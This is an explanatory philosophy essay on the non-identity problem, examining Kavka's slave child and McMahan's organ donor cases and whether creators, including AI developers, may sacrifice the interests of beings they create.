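# Kavka's slave child, McMahan's organ donor, and whether creators may sacrifice the interests of the beings they make

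## Why is it hard to say that a creator has wronged the being it made?

Kavka's slave child and McMahan's organ donor are two thought experiments in procreative ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about bringing new individuals into existence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* outlines the first, which comes from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A couple take $50,000 and sign a binding contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to a wealthy man as his slave. The child suffers in slavery but has a life worth living.

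In the second case, named after the philosopher Jeff McMahan, people create someone in order to use that person's organs. Here too, the person has a life worth living and would not have existed without the plan to use their organs.

Kavka called the couple's conduct "outrageous", and it is hard to disagree, but it is much harder to say how they have wronged the child. People who complain of an injury normally mean that they would have been better off without it. The slave child cannot make that complaint, because without the contract the child would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It is the difficulty of saying what is wrong with an act that gives someone a flawed life worth living, when that person would not otherwise have existed. It is so named because the better-off child the parents might have had instead is not identical with the child they actually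 have.

### Who comes into existence

A person grows from one egg and one sperm cell. Neither cell survives for long, and a different pairing would very plausibly produce a different person, as distinct as a sibling. Suppose a couple conceive a child after one of them takes a long shower. If the shower had been shorter, a different sperm cell would very probably have reached the egg, and they would have had a different child. In *Persons in Prospect*, Velleman applies this point to whole populations. The people who run short of resources in the twenty-second century because of present wastefulness will owe their existence to couplings that would never have happened if their forebears had turned down their thermostats and showered less often. Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* also starts from the fact that which people come to exist depends on the exact conditions in which their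 parents procreate, which he calls the "precariousness" of existence.

In the slave child case, this biology matters only if the couple might have had a child anyway. If they conceive only for the money, they would have had no child without the contract. If they wanted a child anyway, the biology matters because a free child conceived on another night would have been the slave's sibling, not the slave.

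The phrase "the couple's child" refers to one child if the couple sign the contract and another if they do not, so saying that "the couple's child" would have been better off without the contract compares two different children. Several philosophers have tried to build an account of harm on such descriptions. Derek Parfit objected that no familiar moral principle leads from a comparison between two different children to a wrong done to one of them. And if the couple would otherwise have had no child, there is no second child to compare.

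Several people contributed to the problem's development. In *Problems of Population Theory*, McMahan (1981) reviewed a 1978 collection of essays and found that Thomas Schwartz's was largely about what Parfit had called "the Identity Problem" in a paper then unpublished. Parfit had raised the problem as an objection to moral theories based only on how acts affect particular people. Such theories provide no direct objection to a policy that ruins the further future, since after several generations nobody alive would have existed under a different policy. Schwartz kept this kind of theory and accepted, with some qualifications, that we have no obligation to avoid lowering the quality of life in the distant future. On McMahan's reading, Schwartz's only stated reason for thinking that obligations must always be owed to particular people was that he could not see how it could be otherwise. Kavka's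 paper followed in 1982, and Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons*, which uses the problem's present name, in 1984.

### The argument from existence

A creator can turn the problem into a defence. To state it exactly, one needs some definitions.

A life is worth living if its good elements outweigh its bad ones for the one who lives it. A life can meet this low standard and still contain a great deal of misery, which is why Kavka could stipulate that his slave's life is worth living. McMahan (2001), in *Wrongful Life*, distinguishes a life that someone finds worth living from a life that is in fact good for that person. His example is Hitler, who was apparently well satisfied with his adult life, even though it was a dreadful life for anyone to have, Hitler included. But McMahan doubts that the distinction makes much difference in this field, because he can find hardly any condition, predictable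 before a life begins, that clearly makes the life bad for someone who will enjoy it.

Comparative harm is an effect that leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. Noncomparative harm is an effect that is bad for someone in itself, such as pain or injury, whatever the alternative was. A surgeon who opens a patient's chest to save her life causes a noncomparative harm, the wound, but no comparative harm, because the patient is better off for the operation. Comparative harm can also occur without noncomparative harm, as when a thief intercepts a letter containing an unexpected legacy and leaves the heir worse off without causing any pain.

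A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) defines the term similarly, as something with moral interests in its own right. A child is a moral patient, unlike a kidney. Only a moral patient can be wronged, so what follows about creators applies to a bred animal or an AI system only if it is a moral patient.

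The defence, which can go by the name of the argument from existence, then runs as follows.

1. The being has a life worth living.
2. Without the creator's act, the being would never have existed.
3. An act harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
4. An act that harms nobody wrongs nobody.
5. So the creator wrongs nobody.

The first two steps together should show that the act did not leave the being worse off. In *Preventing the Existence of People with Disabilities*, McMahan accepts that simply causing someone to exist cannot be bad for them if their life is worth living. Step 3 takes us from "not worse off" to "not harmed", and step 4 from "not harmed" to "not wronged". The argument also assumes that the act harms no third party, since a neighbour whom the couple injured in the process would have an ordinary complaint.

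Step 1 makes the argument from existence easier to accept, though the argument may not strictly need it. The philosopher David Heyd thinks it makes no sense to compare how well off someone is with how well off they would have been had they never existed. If he is right, no act of creation can leave anyone worse off, not even a child whose life is nothing but misery. Heyd accepts that consequence, but it is a serious one. Jan Narveson held that conceiving a child can neither benefit nor harm it, yet he also wanted to say that the misery of a possible child is a reason not to conceive it. McMahan pointed out that Narveson's theory did not allow him to say both, because if conception is never a harm, the child's misery cannot make being conceived bad for the child. With step 1 in place, the argument covers the slave child and the organ donor but does not excuse someone who creates a being for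 a life worse than nothing.

Even if the couple wrong nobody, it does not follow that they do nothing wrong. A creator who wants to draw that stronger conclusion must also assume the person-affecting intuition that, in Parfit's phrase, "what is bad must be bad for someone".

Bradley and Saad consider the same defence for an AI system. They imagine a company that builds Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain, and subjects her to painful training, memory erasure and deception to make her safe. The company could object that Emma gains more than she loses by being alive, and that since no responsible developer could skip the safety tests, the only other real option was never to build her. Bradley and Saad reject the objection but count it among the more plausible ones. Step 2, that Emma would not have existed otherwise, is supported here by a fact about the company's choices, namely that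 it would not have built her on other terms. For a couple who conceive only for the money, the support is likewise a fact about their choices.

### A child who could have been better off

Comparing these cases with one in which the complaint is straightforward shows what is peculiar about them. McMahan describes a physician who negligently prescribes a powerful drug to a woman in the eighth month of pregnancy. The drug damages the fetus's brain, and the child grows up with a moderate cognitive impairment. On McMahan's view, each of us began to exist when the brain first became capable of consciousness, somewhere between the twentieth and the twenty-eighth week of gestation, so the child already existed when the physician acted. The same child would have had an unimpaired life if the physician had taken care. This is comparative harm, and it is clear without any theory that the physician owes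 the child compensation.

McMahan then considers negligence before conception. A couple ask for genetic screening, but the physician carries it out negligently and tells them there is no risk, and they have a child with the same impairment. With proper screening, a laboratory would have corrected the defect in a single sperm cell and combined it with an egg, and the couple would almost certainly have had a different child. The parents have a grievance in both cases. But the child in the screening case owes its existence to the negligence, so the negligence was not worse for it as long as its life is worth living.

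Courts meet this difficulty in "wrongful life" suits, brought on behalf of a child against medical staff who failed to warn the parents of a serious genetic or chromosomal disorder, or failed to use the available tests properly. Careful staff could have enabled the couple to have a different, healthier child, but could not have given this child a life without the disorder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most courts have felt forced to deny the child's claim because negligence law requires that the claimant be worse off.

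Parfit argued that the difference in timing between such pairs of cases makes no moral difference. In the screening case, the objection to what the physician does cannot be that the child is worse off. If the objection is the same in the drug case, it cannot be that the child is worse off there either. On Parfit's view, the objection must therefore be impersonal, meaning that it concerns how good the outcome is, regardless of whom it is good for. He held that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome in which people have a lower quality of life is worse. McMahan (2013) gives a simple example of this kind of reason. Of two possible people, one would live well for eighty years and the other for sixty, and nothing else important differs. The outcome with the longer life seems better, so there is a reason to prefer it, although the person with the shorter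 life would have nothing to complain of.

Parfit's principle works for the screening case, but McMahan raises an objection from the drug case. If the physician has merely made the world contain less good, it is unclear why he should owe anything to that child in particular. The principle also doesn't apply to the slave child when the alternative was no child, because it compares outcomes with equal numbers of people, and here one outcome contains an extra person. Extending the principle to add up the wellbeing in each outcome makes the case against the couple even weaker. The slave's life is by stipulation worth living, so it adds to the total, and other things being equal the couple have improved the world.

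It is also too simple to say that one should never create a life with a serious flaw that the child cannot escape. McMahan observes that most people see nothing wrong with a couple having a disabled child if any child of theirs would have the same disability, the child's life would be worth living, and the parents' motives are not discreditable. Like the slave child's parents, this couple must choose between having this child and having none. There are two obvious candidates for the difference between the cases. The slave child's parents want the child for what they can get for it, and other people will inflict the child's misfortune, by arrangement, after it is born.

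Replies to the argument from existence differ in which step they deny. Those who deny step 1 insist that a life as a slave, or as an intended source of organs, is bad for the person on the whole, even if the person is glad to be alive. Step 2 looks weaker if we treat creating the being and using it as separate acts, because by the time the owner or surgeon acts, the being already exists and could go on living if left alone. Philosophers who believe in noncomparative harm reject step 3. They hold that pain and injury harm the person who suffers them, even if that person would otherwise never have existed. Others deny step 4, arguing that one can violate people's rights or exploit them without leaving them worse off. Kavka explored a related idea, that a creator can act wrongly towards a child without harming it. David Boonin accepts step 5 and concludes that the couple do nothing wrong, but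 some of his opponents could accept it too and still condemn the couple for their motives and attitudes.

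## What happens in Kavka's slave child case, and what did he conclude?

Gregory Kavka (1947–1994) taught philosophy at the University of California, Irvine. He had already written about future people in the 1978 collection that McMahan reviewed. God and the Good Life's page *Gregory Kavka “The Futurity Problem”* credits him with helping to establish the ethics of nuclear deterrence as a field.

Kavka's slave child case appears in a paper about a policy question, whether present people must control growth so that future people have better living conditions. Robert Adams, Parfit and Schwartz had independently found the same argument that they need not, at least for the sake of anyone beyond the next few generations. A couple deciding whether to conceive face a similar choice on a smaller scale, which makes it much easier to judge.

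### The contract

The couple who accept the wealthy man's $50,000 would otherwise have no child. The contract is legally binding, so slavery must be legal in their society. *The Ethics of Procreation* (2010), a blog post that retells the case, adds that the couple want the money for a yacht and know they cannot withdraw after signing. In its version, the master turns out to be fairly enlightened, and the slave does not wish he had never been born.

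The couple's reason for wanting the $50,000 matters. If they needed it to feed children they already had, we would have to weigh one child's slavery against other children's hunger. But they want it for a yacht, which nobody needs, so even a modest objection would be enough to reject the contract.

The stipulation that the child's life is worth living is harder to keep in mind. Real parents who sold a baby could not know that its owner would be kind, and with a cruel owner the child's life might be worse than no life at all. Some of our outrage may therefore be about the gamble. To judge Kavka's case, we have to imagine that the couple have a reliable guarantee that the child will be a slave for life and still have a life worth living. Their conduct seems outrageous even then, but the easiest explanation, that they gambled with the child's welfare, no longer applies.

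### The pleasure pill

Two pages earlier, Kavka describes a milder case. Someone about to have sex, who may conceive a child, can first take a pill that makes the sex very slightly more pleasurable but ensures that any resulting child will have a mild handicap. Stopping to take the pill changes the moment of conception, so a different sperm cell reaches the egg. The child with the handicap would never have existed if the parent hadn't taken the pill, and a mild handicap is far from enough to make a life not worth living.

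Surely the parent should not take the pill. If it damaged a child who was already on the way, the objection would be obvious, since the parent would have traded that child's health for a moment's extra pleasure. In the pill case, the healthy child would have been somebody else, and the question is whether the objection still holds. No other wrong complicates the case, since nobody sells the child or plans to mistreat it, and its parents may love it.

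In the slave child case, the couple choose between this child and no child, with no healthy sibling as an alternative. This makes the case much harder for any theory that explains the wrong by pointing to someone who could have lived better. But the case also involves a buyer, a profit and a lifetime under another person's control. Disgust at slavery can easily affect how we judge the couple's decision to conceive, whether or not that decision was wrong, so the case is better evidence that something is wrong than of what is wrong.

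### Why the same-number principle does not settle it

Parfit's principle for outcomes with equal numbers of people, or the same-number principle, gives a fairly simple answer to the pleasure pill case. Under this principle, the outcome in which people live less well is worse, even if it is worse for nobody.

Parfit's example of two medical programmes, which McMahan discusses, shows how the same-number principle works. Some women have a condition that would give any child they conceived a handicap, but the condition always disappears within two months. A testing programme would find these women and advise them to wait. With the programme, 1,000 healthy children are born each year, and without it 1,000 different children are born with the handicap. Cancelling the programme is not worse for any of the children with the handicap, because they would not have existed if it had continued. But the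 same number of children are born either way, and those born without the programme live less well, so on the same-number principle it is worse to cancel. The pleasure pill case has the same structure, with one child in each outcome.

Kavka proposed a principle much like this and then rejected it, just before discussing the slave child case. In that case, the couple's alternative is to have no child, so the two choices would result in different numbers of people and the principle does not apply.

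One might try to extend the principle to choices that affect how many people exist. *Future generations* (Parfit, 1982) replied to Kavka in the same issue of the journal and, according to McMahan, reworked the principle that Kavka had dropped. Under the reworked version, we should, other things being equal, do whatever would benefit people most, assuming that being caused to exist can be a benefit. Alarmingly, this favours signing the contract, which gives the couple a yacht, the wealthy man a slave and the child a life worth living, while refusing benefits nobody. Parfit appealed to the burden on parents to explain why most people have no duty to have unwanted children. That burden might excuse the couple for refusing to sign, but it gives them no reason to refuse.

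Other ways of counting wellbeing can condemn the contract, though they have drawbacks. The average view ranks outcomes by average wellbeing, so creating a slave whose life is worse than average makes the world worse. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this view also implies people should not have a very happy child if everyone already alive is happier still. Critical-level utilitarianism sets a level somewhat above a life barely worth living, and a new life counts in favour of an outcome only by the amount it exceeds that level. A slave's life could be worth living and still fall below the level, so creating it would make the outcome worse.

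On this view, it can be better to add a few miserable people than many people whose lives are worth living. Suppose the critical level is 10. Adding a hundred people with lives at 5, all worth living, contributes 100 × (5 − 10) = −500. Adding ten people with lives at −10, all worse than nothing, contributes 10 × (−10 − 10) = −200, which is the better result. Philosophers call this implication the sadistic conclusion, and few accept it.

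### Restricted lives

Kavka's own proposal also sets a standard above a life barely worth living, but of a different sort. He defines a restricted life as one that is "significantly deficient in one or more of ..." in which human lives normally have value. He adds that restricted lives will typically be worth living for the people who have them. The argument against the couple builds on his claim that it is undesirable in itself, from a moral point of view, for people to live such lives.

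1. Freedom is one of the major respects in which human lives are generally valuable.
2. A slave has hardly any freedom, so the slave child's life is restricted, even though it is worth living.
3. It is in itself undesirable that anyone should live a restricted life.
4. If the couple sign, someone will live a restricted life, and if they refuse, this will not happen.
5. So the couple have a moral reason to refuse, and their wish for a yacht is too trivial to outweigh it.

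The argument doesn't depend on comparing the slave with a free sibling, so it works where the same-number principle failed. It also differs from critical-level utilitarianism, on which only a life's total wellbeing matters. A pampered, naturally cheerful slave might have more wellbeing than many free people, but his life would still be restricted because even a great deal of pleasure does not make up for a deficiency in freedom.

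McMahan uses "restricted life" differently from Kavka, for lives like Hitler's that are bad for the people who live them, even though those people are satisfied with them. He doubts that there are many such lives, but this doubt doesn't apply to the slave child, whose life is restricted in Kavka's sense and still worth living. Kavka's view also doesn't imply that ending a restricted life would be a kindness, since the life is good for the person who lives it.

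However, Kavka's notion of a restricted life applies narrowly, as Parfit noted in his reply. A mild handicap is hardly a significant deficiency in one of the major respects that make life valuable. So the child in the pleasure pill case probably does not have a restricted life, and Kavka's proposal gives no objection to the pill. McMahan raises a similar difficulty for theories on which only serious conditions count as harm. He imagines a physician whose negligent screening leads a couple to have a child with an IQ of 90 instead of a different child with an IQ of 150. The physician seems open to the same criticism as one whose negligence led to a severe impairment, yet an IQ of 90 is ordinary. Any theory with a threshold will miss cases like this. It seems best to keep the same-number principle for such cases and use the notion of a restricted life where that principle does not apply.

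### Disability, poverty and the enslaved couple

If restricted lives are undesirable, that may count against having a child with a serious disability, depending on the disability. Many disabled people's lives lack nothing major, and some of what their lives do lack is missing because other people have not provided it. But some conditions seem to fit Kavka's definition of a restricted life, and for some couples, any child they conceived would have such a condition.

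The best reply on Kavka's behalf is that the undesirability of a restricted life is one reason among others. McMahan develops this kind of reply for restricted lives in his own sense, and it works at least as well for Kavka's. A couple's wish for a child can be weighty enough to justify having one with a restricted life, but only if they cannot have an unrestricted child, who would satisfy the same wish. McMahan adds that parents who do have a child with a restricted life must make sacrifices for it beyond the normal burdens of raising a child. The slave child's parents have no comparable justification. They do not want a child, their wish for a yacht carries very little weight, and they plan to make no sacrifices.

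The reply is still somewhat uncomfortable, because excusing the disabled child's parents implies that they did something that needs an excuse. McMahan thinks they need no excuse, because the good things in the child's life make up for the disability. Kavka cannot say that without also accepting that the good things in the slave's life make up for the slavery.

A related worry applies to ordinary parents, because every conception carries some risk of a severe congenital condition. McMahan argues, against theories that treat such conditions as harms, that if the good in a life can never offset the condition, then the likelihood of a good life cannot offset the risk of the condition. There would then be an objection to every decision to have a child. One could answer that the parents' interest in having a child outweighs a small risk, though not a near certainty. McMahan finds it hard to believe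 that ordinary parents need to appeal to their own interests to justify having a child. Kavka's proposal is less exposed to this objection if the fact that a life would be unrestricted counts in favour of creating it, because the large chance of an unrestricted life could then outweigh the small chance of a restricted one. But this assumes that there is a reason to create happy people, which many philosophers deny.

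The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a couple who are slaves and cannot escape, so any child they have is sure to be a slave too. The encyclopedia uses the case against theories on which creating a slave violates the child's rights, but it is just as much a problem for Kavka. The couple's child could have exactly the same life as Kavka's slave child, with the same master and the same work. If the reason against creating the child is that its life would be restricted, the enslaved couple has the same reason as the couple with the yacht. Yet few people would say that the enslaved couple does wrong in having a child. Their interest in having a family is much stronger than anyone's interest in a yacht, and that may be enough to explain the difference. The same points apply to a couple too poor to give a child much schooling or security.

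Another point in Kavka's favor is that his proposal concerns what is undesirable about the state of the world. The obvious remedy for slavery and severe poverty is to end them, and the people most able to do that are rarely the slaves and the poor. Still, it is odd that on this proposal the two couples differ only in the strength of the considerations that weigh against that undesirability. The couple who sold their child seem to have done something to it that the enslaved couple did not.

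### Creating someone merely as a means

Suppose the slave child grows up, escapes, and demands the $50,000 from his parents. He seems to have a claim to it. But McMahan's objection to Parfit's impersonal principle seems just as strong here, since it is not obvious that the parents owe him in particular for bringing about an undesirable state of the world. It is also unclear how a proposal about such states could support Kavka's thought that the parents acted "wrongly toward" the child.

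His other proposal, which looks more promising on this point, comes from Kant's rule that one must never treat a rational being merely as a means, but always at the same time as an end in itself. The slaveholder plainly breaks this rule, but it is less clear that the couple break it when they sign, because there is no child yet for them to treat. Kavka therefore amended the rule to also forbid treating the creation of rational beings merely as a means.

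The couple violate the amended rule, which forbids treating a child's creation merely as a means. They want a yacht and have a child to get it. They would have no child if nobody paid them, and how the child's life will go doesn't enter into their reasons. This verdict doesn't depend on comparing the slave's life with a better life or with no life. Someone who accepts the rule can therefore grant that the couple harmed nobody and still reject step 4 of the argument from existence, which moves from "not harmed" to "not wronged". The enslaved couple don't violate the rule if they want a child to love. Later philosophers have built on this contrast in accounts of exploitation and of what parents owe.

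People have always had children for reasons of their own, though. A king wants an heir, a farmer wants another pair of hands, and a lonely couple want company in old age. If the amended rule forbade all of this, it would condemn a large part of the human race. The word "merely" is meant to prevent that. A farmer may want a son who can help with the harvest and also want the boy to have a good life. We can tell whether he does by what happens when the two conflict. If the son would rather be a teacher, a father who treats him as an end will let him go, even if he loses the farm. The couple with the yacht cannot respond to their child's wishes in this way, because they signed an irrevocable contract before the child had any.

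A harder case is the king who conceives a child only to secure the succession and comes to love it afterwards. Kavka's rule, read strictly as a rule about the motive for creating someone, implies that he acted wrongly. That seems too harsh if he always meant to bring the child up decently.

The rule may also be too lenient if it is about motives. The slave child's parents could sincerely say that they were not thinking only of the yacht, and were also glad to give someone a life worth living, which they would not have done without the wealthy man's money. If a kind thought about the child is enough to treat it as an end, then any creator can satisfy the rule by having such a thought, and the rule wrongly permits selling the child. Treating a rational being as an end must at least include respecting its capacity to decide for itself how to live, and selling the child into lifelong slavery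 fails to do that. It therefore seems better to apply the rule to what the creators plan for the child than to how they feel about it. The king then passes, provided that he leaves his heir free to refuse the crown, and the couple fail however warm their feelings are.

In an example of McMahan's that tests this reading, two specialists in genetic engineering want a child who will never wish, or be able, to live apart from them. They alter a sperm cell so that the child will have a moderately severe cognitive impairment. The child's life is worth living, and without the alteration they would have had a different child. They want a companion, as many parents do, and may be devoted to the child, so it is difficult to show that they treat its creation merely as a means. Yet they planned for a child who will never be able to decide to leave, which looks like a subtler version of what is wrong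 with the slave contract. The same-number principle provides a simpler objection, which is that they could have had an unimpaired child instead.

Kavka defines restricted lives by what makes human lives valuable, and his amended rule protects only rational beings. So neither proposal, as he formulated it, covers breeding an animal for a purpose that will make it suffer, even if the animal is a moral patient.

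The Kantian rule also does little to answer the policy question that Kavka began with. A generation that uses up its resources does not have children in order to do so, though the children will have less as a result. The idea of a restricted life gives a reason to control growth if the resulting shortages would be severe, but not if future people would merely be somewhat poorer than they could have been. Matthew Rendall, a lecturer at Nottingham, draws on Kavka to propose a principle of distributive justice that covers these milder cases. He argues that children should have a minimum level of wellbeing whenever possible, and a fair share of benefits and burdens. On his view, it is wrong to take more than our share from those who come later, even if we leave them neither sick nor destitute, and even if they would willingly give up their claim to it.

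## What does the organ donor case add?

Kavka's two proposals assess the couple by their decision to conceive. But anyone who creates a being in order to use it must act again once it exists, and by then it has a life of its own to lose. In the organ donor case this later act is a killing, which is much harder to overlook than handing over a newborn.

Suppose several wealthy patients learn that a slow disease will destroy their organs in about twenty years. They pay a couple to conceive a child with matching tissue, and a kind family brings him up without telling him about the plan. He is happy. Soon after his twentieth birthday, surgeons anaesthetise him in his sleep and take his heart, liver and lungs, and he dies without pain. Nobody would have conceived him if the patients had not needed organs. This version illustrates the structure of McMahan's case, but the wording and details are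 not his.

Hardly anyone would let the surgeons take the donor's organs, yet the argument from existence seems to apply equally to the patients and to Kavka's couple. The donor's twenty happy years are worth having, and without the plan the donor would never have existed.

McMahan (1999), in *Cloning, killing, and identity*, discusses a similar plan, in which a patient who needs a transplant has himself cloned and takes the organ from the clone. McMahan considers only operations that would kill the clone. He thinks that if the clone had to reach the age of two before the organ was ready, killing the child for it would be out of the question. The child would exist only because the patient needed an organ, but McMahan does not count this in favour of killing the child.

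McMahan does defend killing the clone before it can become conscious. In this paper he estimates that consciousness becomes possible about 28 to 30 weeks after fertilisation, and on his view someone who ends the clone's development before then only prevents a person from existing. He also mentions suppressing the genes for the cerebral hemispheres, so that the organism never becomes conscious and its organs can grow for longer. He argues that such an organism has no more interests than a plant, so nobody would need the argument from existence to defend using it, whereas using the organ donor is a problem because he is a moral patient.

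### Two choices and three outcomes

The patients first choose whether to create a donor and then, when he is 20, whether to have him killed. If we count each good year as one unit, purely for illustration, the possible outcomes compare as follows.

| Outcome | Good years for the donor | Possible before conception? | Possible when he is 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Donor: the patients never arrange the conception | (nobody to have any) | Yes | No |
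| Short Life: the surgeons kill him at 20 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Long Life: everyone leaves him alone and he lives to 80 | 80 | Yes | Yes |

Before conception, the patients can compare Short Life with No Donor and find no reason to be ashamed of choosing Short Life. As McMahan argues in *The Morality of Causing People to Exist*, creating someone whose life is worth living cannot make things worse for that person. The table gives no number for No Donor because zero would mean that the donor's life contained as much bad as good, and in No Donor the donor never exists.

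By the donor's twentieth birthday, No Donor is no longer possible, because he has already existed for twenty years. The surgeons can choose only between a life of 20 units and a life of 80, so killing him deprives him of 60. McMahan argues that this compares a shorter life with a longer one, not existence with nonexistence, even though a dead man does not exist. The killing is therefore an ordinary comparative harm.

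The organ donor case shows that the argument from existence is ambiguous. According to step 2, the being would never have existed without the creator's act. This is true if the act is the conception but false if it is the surgery, since without the surgery the donor would have lived for another sixty years. Anyone who uses the argument to excuse the surgery has shown only that the conception was harmless.

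McMahan's definition of a possible person helps locate the mistake. He calls someone a possible person relative to a choice if that person would exist in some of its outcomes but not others. The donor is a possible person relative to the patients' choice about conception, but he is an existing person relative to the choice about surgery, like anyone else in the hospital.

A defender of the patients can reply that we should judge the conception and the killing together. The patients always planned to give the donor twenty years rather than eighty and then take his organs, and this package was good for him. But suppose the family that brings him up also has a daughter of the same age, whom her parents conceived out of love. On the package view, the surgeons may kill the son for his organs but may not kill the daughter, although both want to live and would lose sixty years. The only difference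 between them is what strangers intended before either existed, and it is hard to see how a plan the son never heard of could deprive him of the protection his sister has.

In *Compensation for Wrongful Life?*, McMahan compares two acts with equally bad motives. In the first, a man kills a 60-year-old who would have lived well until 80. In the second, he causes someone to exist who will live to 60, when a different person could have existed instead and lived to 80. Both acts prevent twenty years of good life, but only the killing deprives someone of those years. McMahan doubts that even Parfit, who thought such a difference does not matter morally, could comfortably have treated the two acts as equally bad.

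McMahan's other pair of cases involves less serious acts. In the first, a woman chooses the father of her child from several equally clever and virtuous friends, and on a whim she picks the ugly one. Her child is ugly too, which disadvantages him in various ways. In the second, she picks a handsome father, but some time after the boy's birth, again on a whim, she disfigures him. The disfigured child seems to have a much stronger claim to damages, although the two boys look alike.

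These pairs do not prove quite as much as McMahan wants. Killing and disfiguring people violate their rights, and Parfit could say that this makes those acts worse, whether or not they leave anyone worse off. But that reply does not help the patients, because the surgery both violates the donor's rights and leaves him worse off.

The objection to the surgery goes beyond the sixty years the donor loses. Suppose he has a weak artery in his brain and would have died at 21 anyway. The surgery then takes one year from him instead of sixty, but it is surely more than one-sixtieth as bad. In his paper on cloning, McMahan says killing is wrong partly because it violates the respect we owe other people as our moral equals, however much or little they stand to lose. He doubts that we owe this respect to a fetus, which lacks self-consciousness and autonomy, but a man of 20 has both.

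The conception is harder to judge. Suppose the patients relent the night before the operation, and the donor lives to 80. If he learns of the plan at 30, he will be horrified, but it's not obvious what damages he could claim, since nothing bad has happened to him. The patients still did wrong by arranging his conception, much as a man does wrong by buying poison to kill his uncle, even if he never uses it. On this account, the conception is wrong because it was preparation for the operation. Whether it also wrongs the donor depends on whether someone can wrong a person without harming them.

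### Building in the death

A patient who followed this analysis might try to eliminate the later choice to kill the donor. If the donor dies at 20 without anyone deciding to kill him, no one ever seems to take sixty years from him. Whether this helps the patients' case depends on how they bring about his early death.

They could implant in the newborn a capsule that releases a fatal drug twenty years later. This is murder with a long delay. The donor already exists when they implant the capsule, and without it he would live to 80.

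The patients could instead alter a gene in the embryo. On McMahan's view nobody exists yet at that stage, so they might claim that the alteration results in a different person, who could not have existed without it. McMahan accepts that radical changes to an embryo can have this effect, but he thinks minor ones do not. If a change only made someone's eyes blue instead of brown, the same person would exist either way. He admits that he has no criterion for separating the two kinds of change, but suggests that a change is more likely to determine who comes to exist if it profoundly affects how the brain develops. A gene that has no effect for twenty years and then stops the donor's breathing looks more like the gene for blue eyes. If so, the same man could have existed without it, and Long Life was still possible when the patients altered the embryo.

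The donor's complaint would then resemble one that McMahan describes. He imagines a frozen embryo that will develop into the same person whenever a clinic implants it. If the clinic implants it during a certain period, the child will have a harmful condition, but not otherwise. A child with the condition would complain that the clinic should have brought it into existence at a better time, not that the clinic should never have done so.

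The patients can rule out Long Life altogether only if the donor's death follows from the same facts that make him who he is. Suppose only one couple could have a child with matching tissue, and both carry an incurable inherited condition. Any child of theirs will live in good health until 20 and then die painlessly in its sleep, with its organs undamaged, so nobody could have given this donor a longer life. The patients pay the couple to conceive, and the surgeons operate only after the donor has died.

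Here the patients can use the argument from existence without ambiguity, and their conduct no longer looks like murder. Kavka's amended rule would still condemn them if they treated the donor's creation merely as a means. But if the couple had wanted a child anyway, loved him, and let the surgeons take his organs after his death, many people would see nothing wrong.

A rescue that McMahan describes supports this more lenient verdict. A rescuer can save only one of two young people. He chooses the one he cannot reach without injuring her, and she lives with a harmful condition, though her life remains well worth living. McMahan thinks the choice is open to criticism but perhaps permissible, and that the woman could not claim damages. Her injury was an unavoidable part of saving her, as the inherited death is an unavoidable part of giving this donor a life. In the original case, the donor's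 death is avoidable because the surgeons could choose not to operate. McMahan also notes that the rescuer intends to benefit the woman, whereas the patients do not intend to benefit the donor.

### Could the slave child have been free?

Kavka's couple also act twice, since they conceive the child and then hand it over at birth. The wealthy man acts against the child every day he keeps it as a slave. He could free it at any time, and it would be better off, so the argument from existence does not justify keeping it enslaved.

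Melinda Roberts, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the non-identity problem, extends the point to the couple. They could have had the same child and kept it free. On her account, roughly, we harm people if we leave them worse off than we could have left them, even if we would not have chosen the better alternative. The slave child then has an ordinary complaint against its parents.

The argument from existence relies on the fact that the couple would have had no child without the money. Roberts considers what else they could have done. They would have had no child only because they did not want one. It was biologically possible for them to conceive on the same night, from the same egg and sperm, without signing anything. Suppose a man pulls a stranger out of a river and takes his wallet. He may truthfully say that he would have let the stranger drown if there had been no wallet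 to take. The stranger is far better off than if the man had stayed at home, but he can still demand his wallet back, because the man could have saved him without robbing him. The couple's unwillingness to have a free child seems no better an excuse.

The binding contract makes Roberts's reply harder to apply. By the time the child exists, the couple have already signed a contract that a court will enforce. If officers would seize the child anyway, handing it over leaves it no worse off than refusing would. The contract then has much the same effect as the fatal capsule, because it settles the child's future before anyone can intervene.

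Still, the contract excuses the couple less than it first appears to. They could flee with the baby, and the penalty for breaking the contract would fall mainly on them. A promise to mistreat a third person doesn't create a moral duty to do it, any more than an assassin's contract does. If escape is impossible, the couple made it so by signing, and Roberts can object to the signing itself, since they could have conceived that child without it. A defender will answer that they never would have, which raises the same issue as the case of the man with the wallet.

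The contract also differs from the inherited condition because people have to carry it out. A judge must enforce it, officers must take the child away, and the owner must go on keeping a slave. Even if the parents cannot prevent the slavery, each of these people could refuse to take part, whereas no one can prevent the inherited death.

Roberts's reply also distinguishes Kavka's couple from the enslaved couple in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, which is hard to do with Kavka's idea of a restricted life. The enslaved parents could not have given any child its freedom, so their child has a complaint against the owner but not against them.

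### Existential debt

Creators might argue instead that the being has no right to complain, because it owes them its life. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza call this the objection from existential debt. They begin with a steer that grazes happily until the rancher kills it for meat. The rancher would not have bred it for any other purpose, and its life has been good overall, so perhaps he has done nothing wrong.

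Next they imagine a robot with a mind like a human's. Its owner built it for $1,000 and pays $10 a month to maintain it, but after a couple of years he would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. When the robot protests that it deserves to go on living, he calls it ungrateful. He says that he gave it two years it would not otherwise have had, and that he would not have built it if he had thought he would have to pay for it forever.

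Schwitzgebel and Garza then describe a couple, Ana and Vijay, whose son lives happily for eight years. On his ninth birthday, they decide they would rather buy a boat than keep paying for him. They cannot easily find anyone else to look after him, so they kill him painlessly. They too can say that they would not have had a child if they had known they would have to support him until he was 18.

Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure how well the defence works for the steer, but they reject it for the robot, because they think the robot's situation is closer to the boy's. Deciding to have a child brings responsibility for the child. The boy does in some sense owe his existence to his parents, but that does not entitle them to kill him.

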